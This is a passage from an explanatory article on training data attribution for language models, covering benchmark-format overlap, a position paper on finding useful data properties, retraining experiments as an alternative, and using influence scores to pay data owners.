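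This undermines the common precaution of computing scores on some of a benchmark's questions and testing on the rest, as Xia and colleagues did with MMLU. The split prevents a model from doing well by memorising answers, but the model can still learn the style and format that all the questions share.

Testing on a different benchmark in a different format is a better safeguard. DsDm's gains on NewsQA are more convincing than gains on SQuAD would be, although both benchmarks ask questions about a passage. HumanEval is an even closer match for MBPP, since both consist of short Python functions. The HumanEval score rose from 55.3% to 67.0% after training on rewritten MBPP problems, which could reflect better programming or just more practice at writing such functions. Asking the model to find a bug or predict a program's output would help distinguish these explanations.

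### Looking for properties instead of rankings

A ranking is also hard to reuse, because it applies to one model and one set of documents. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, by Matlin and several co-authors from the social-reasoning study, argues that attribution should instead identify properties of useful data. If the best documents for arithmetic turned out to be those that show each intermediate step, a developer could train a classifier that needs little compute to find such documents in any new corpus, without computing more influence scores.

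Getting from a score to a rule like this involves several different claims. They separate five:

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution: these data contributed to the behaviour | Influence estimates for a stated target and a stated change to the data | Whether the data will be useful in a later run |
| Explanation: this property accounts for the contribution | Reading the data and comparing rival explanations | Whether the model really depended on that property |
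| Prediction: the relationship holds for new cases | Forecasts checked against results that played no part in making them | Whether a forecast of scores also predicts the effect of changing the data |
| Intervention: changing the data helps | A controlled comparison that also measures other abilities | Why the change helped, and whether it works elsewhere |
| Mechanism: the data shaped the model's computation in this way | A separately tested account linking the data, the model's internal activity and its behaviour | Which data to use next |

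Developers don't have to establish these claims in order. Kou and colleagues' new mixture could be a good choice even if hard problems don't help for the reason they suggest. But a successful intervention doesn't confirm the explanation that inspired it. IF-Guide reduced toxicity, but that result doesn't show whether its selection would work on a new corpus, or whether it would beat a classifier that needs little compute once the compute for influence scores is counted.

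The position paper reports no experiments, but it proposes one that could prove it wrong. Researchers would compute influence scores on a corpus of 10 billion tokens, look for a useful property and build a classifier for it. They would then use the classifier to choose 10 billion tokens from a separate corpus and train a one-billion-parameter model on them from scratch. Rival methods, such as perplexity and quality classifiers, would get the same total budget, including the part used to find the property. Researchers could use whatever a rival method didn't need for extra training or for trying other mixtures.

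The classifier would have to win on unseen tasks that test the same ability, over at least three training runs per method, while keeping any decline in other abilities within limits set in advance. Failing to beat the best alternative for two different target abilities would refute the position at this scale. DATE-LM suggests this would be a hard test, because the educational classifier already matches or beats influence scores with very little compute.

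### Testing the data directly

The main alternative to attribution is to train small models with and without a change to the data and compare their performance. This measures the effect of the change directly, including any interactions between documents, and requires no assumptions about gradients or curvature. Wettig and colleagues found better proportions of topics and formats this way.

Retraining may not even take more compute. At a realistic 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second per processor, the 37,000 processor-hours used in Matlin and colleagues' original study of social reasoning would be enough for more than 250 training runs like DsDm's with 1.3 billion parameters. That would cover removing each of WebOrganizer's 24 topics and 24 formats in turn and training five models each time. The models would be smaller than OLMo3-7B, but they would show what happens when a model is trained without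 the data, which unlearning can't.

Direct tests become impractical when there are many options to compare. Three runs for each of the 576 combinations of topic and format would take 1,728 runs, and a useful property may not match any existing label. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* accepts that direct tests or simpler methods may be enough for some decisions. It argues that attribution is worth doing when a broad category contains documents with opposite effects, or when rival explanations would lead to different rules for choosing data. In those cases, a developer could use the scores to shortlist changes and test each one by retraining.

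### Paying and crediting data owners

Some researchers want to use influence scores to decide how much AI companies should pay the people whose data they train on. Payment for past use depends on the contribution claim, so the owner of a news archive needs evidence that its articles contributed to the model. The price of a new licence depends on the intervention claim, which is that more of those articles would improve the next model.

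Even for past use, the two sides first have to agree on what to measure. If two archives hold the same article, paying each owner for the effect of removing its own copy could give them both nothing. By contrast, LESS gives both copies the full score, as Xia and colleagues acknowledge, so a company could pay twice for the same article.

Data owners also usually can't compute the scores themselves, because they have no access to the company's model. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* tests whether they could train a substitute model instead, assuming they know the full training set. Substitutes gave scores similar to the original model's when they had the same general architecture, even if their size differed, but not when the architecture was different, even if they learned from the original model's outputs.

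The same study found that even untrained models can give informative scores. Such scores would help owners with little computing power, but they weaken the owners' case for payment because they can't reflect anything the company's model learned. An owner would need other evidence, such as the results of retraining without the archive, to show that the data contributed.
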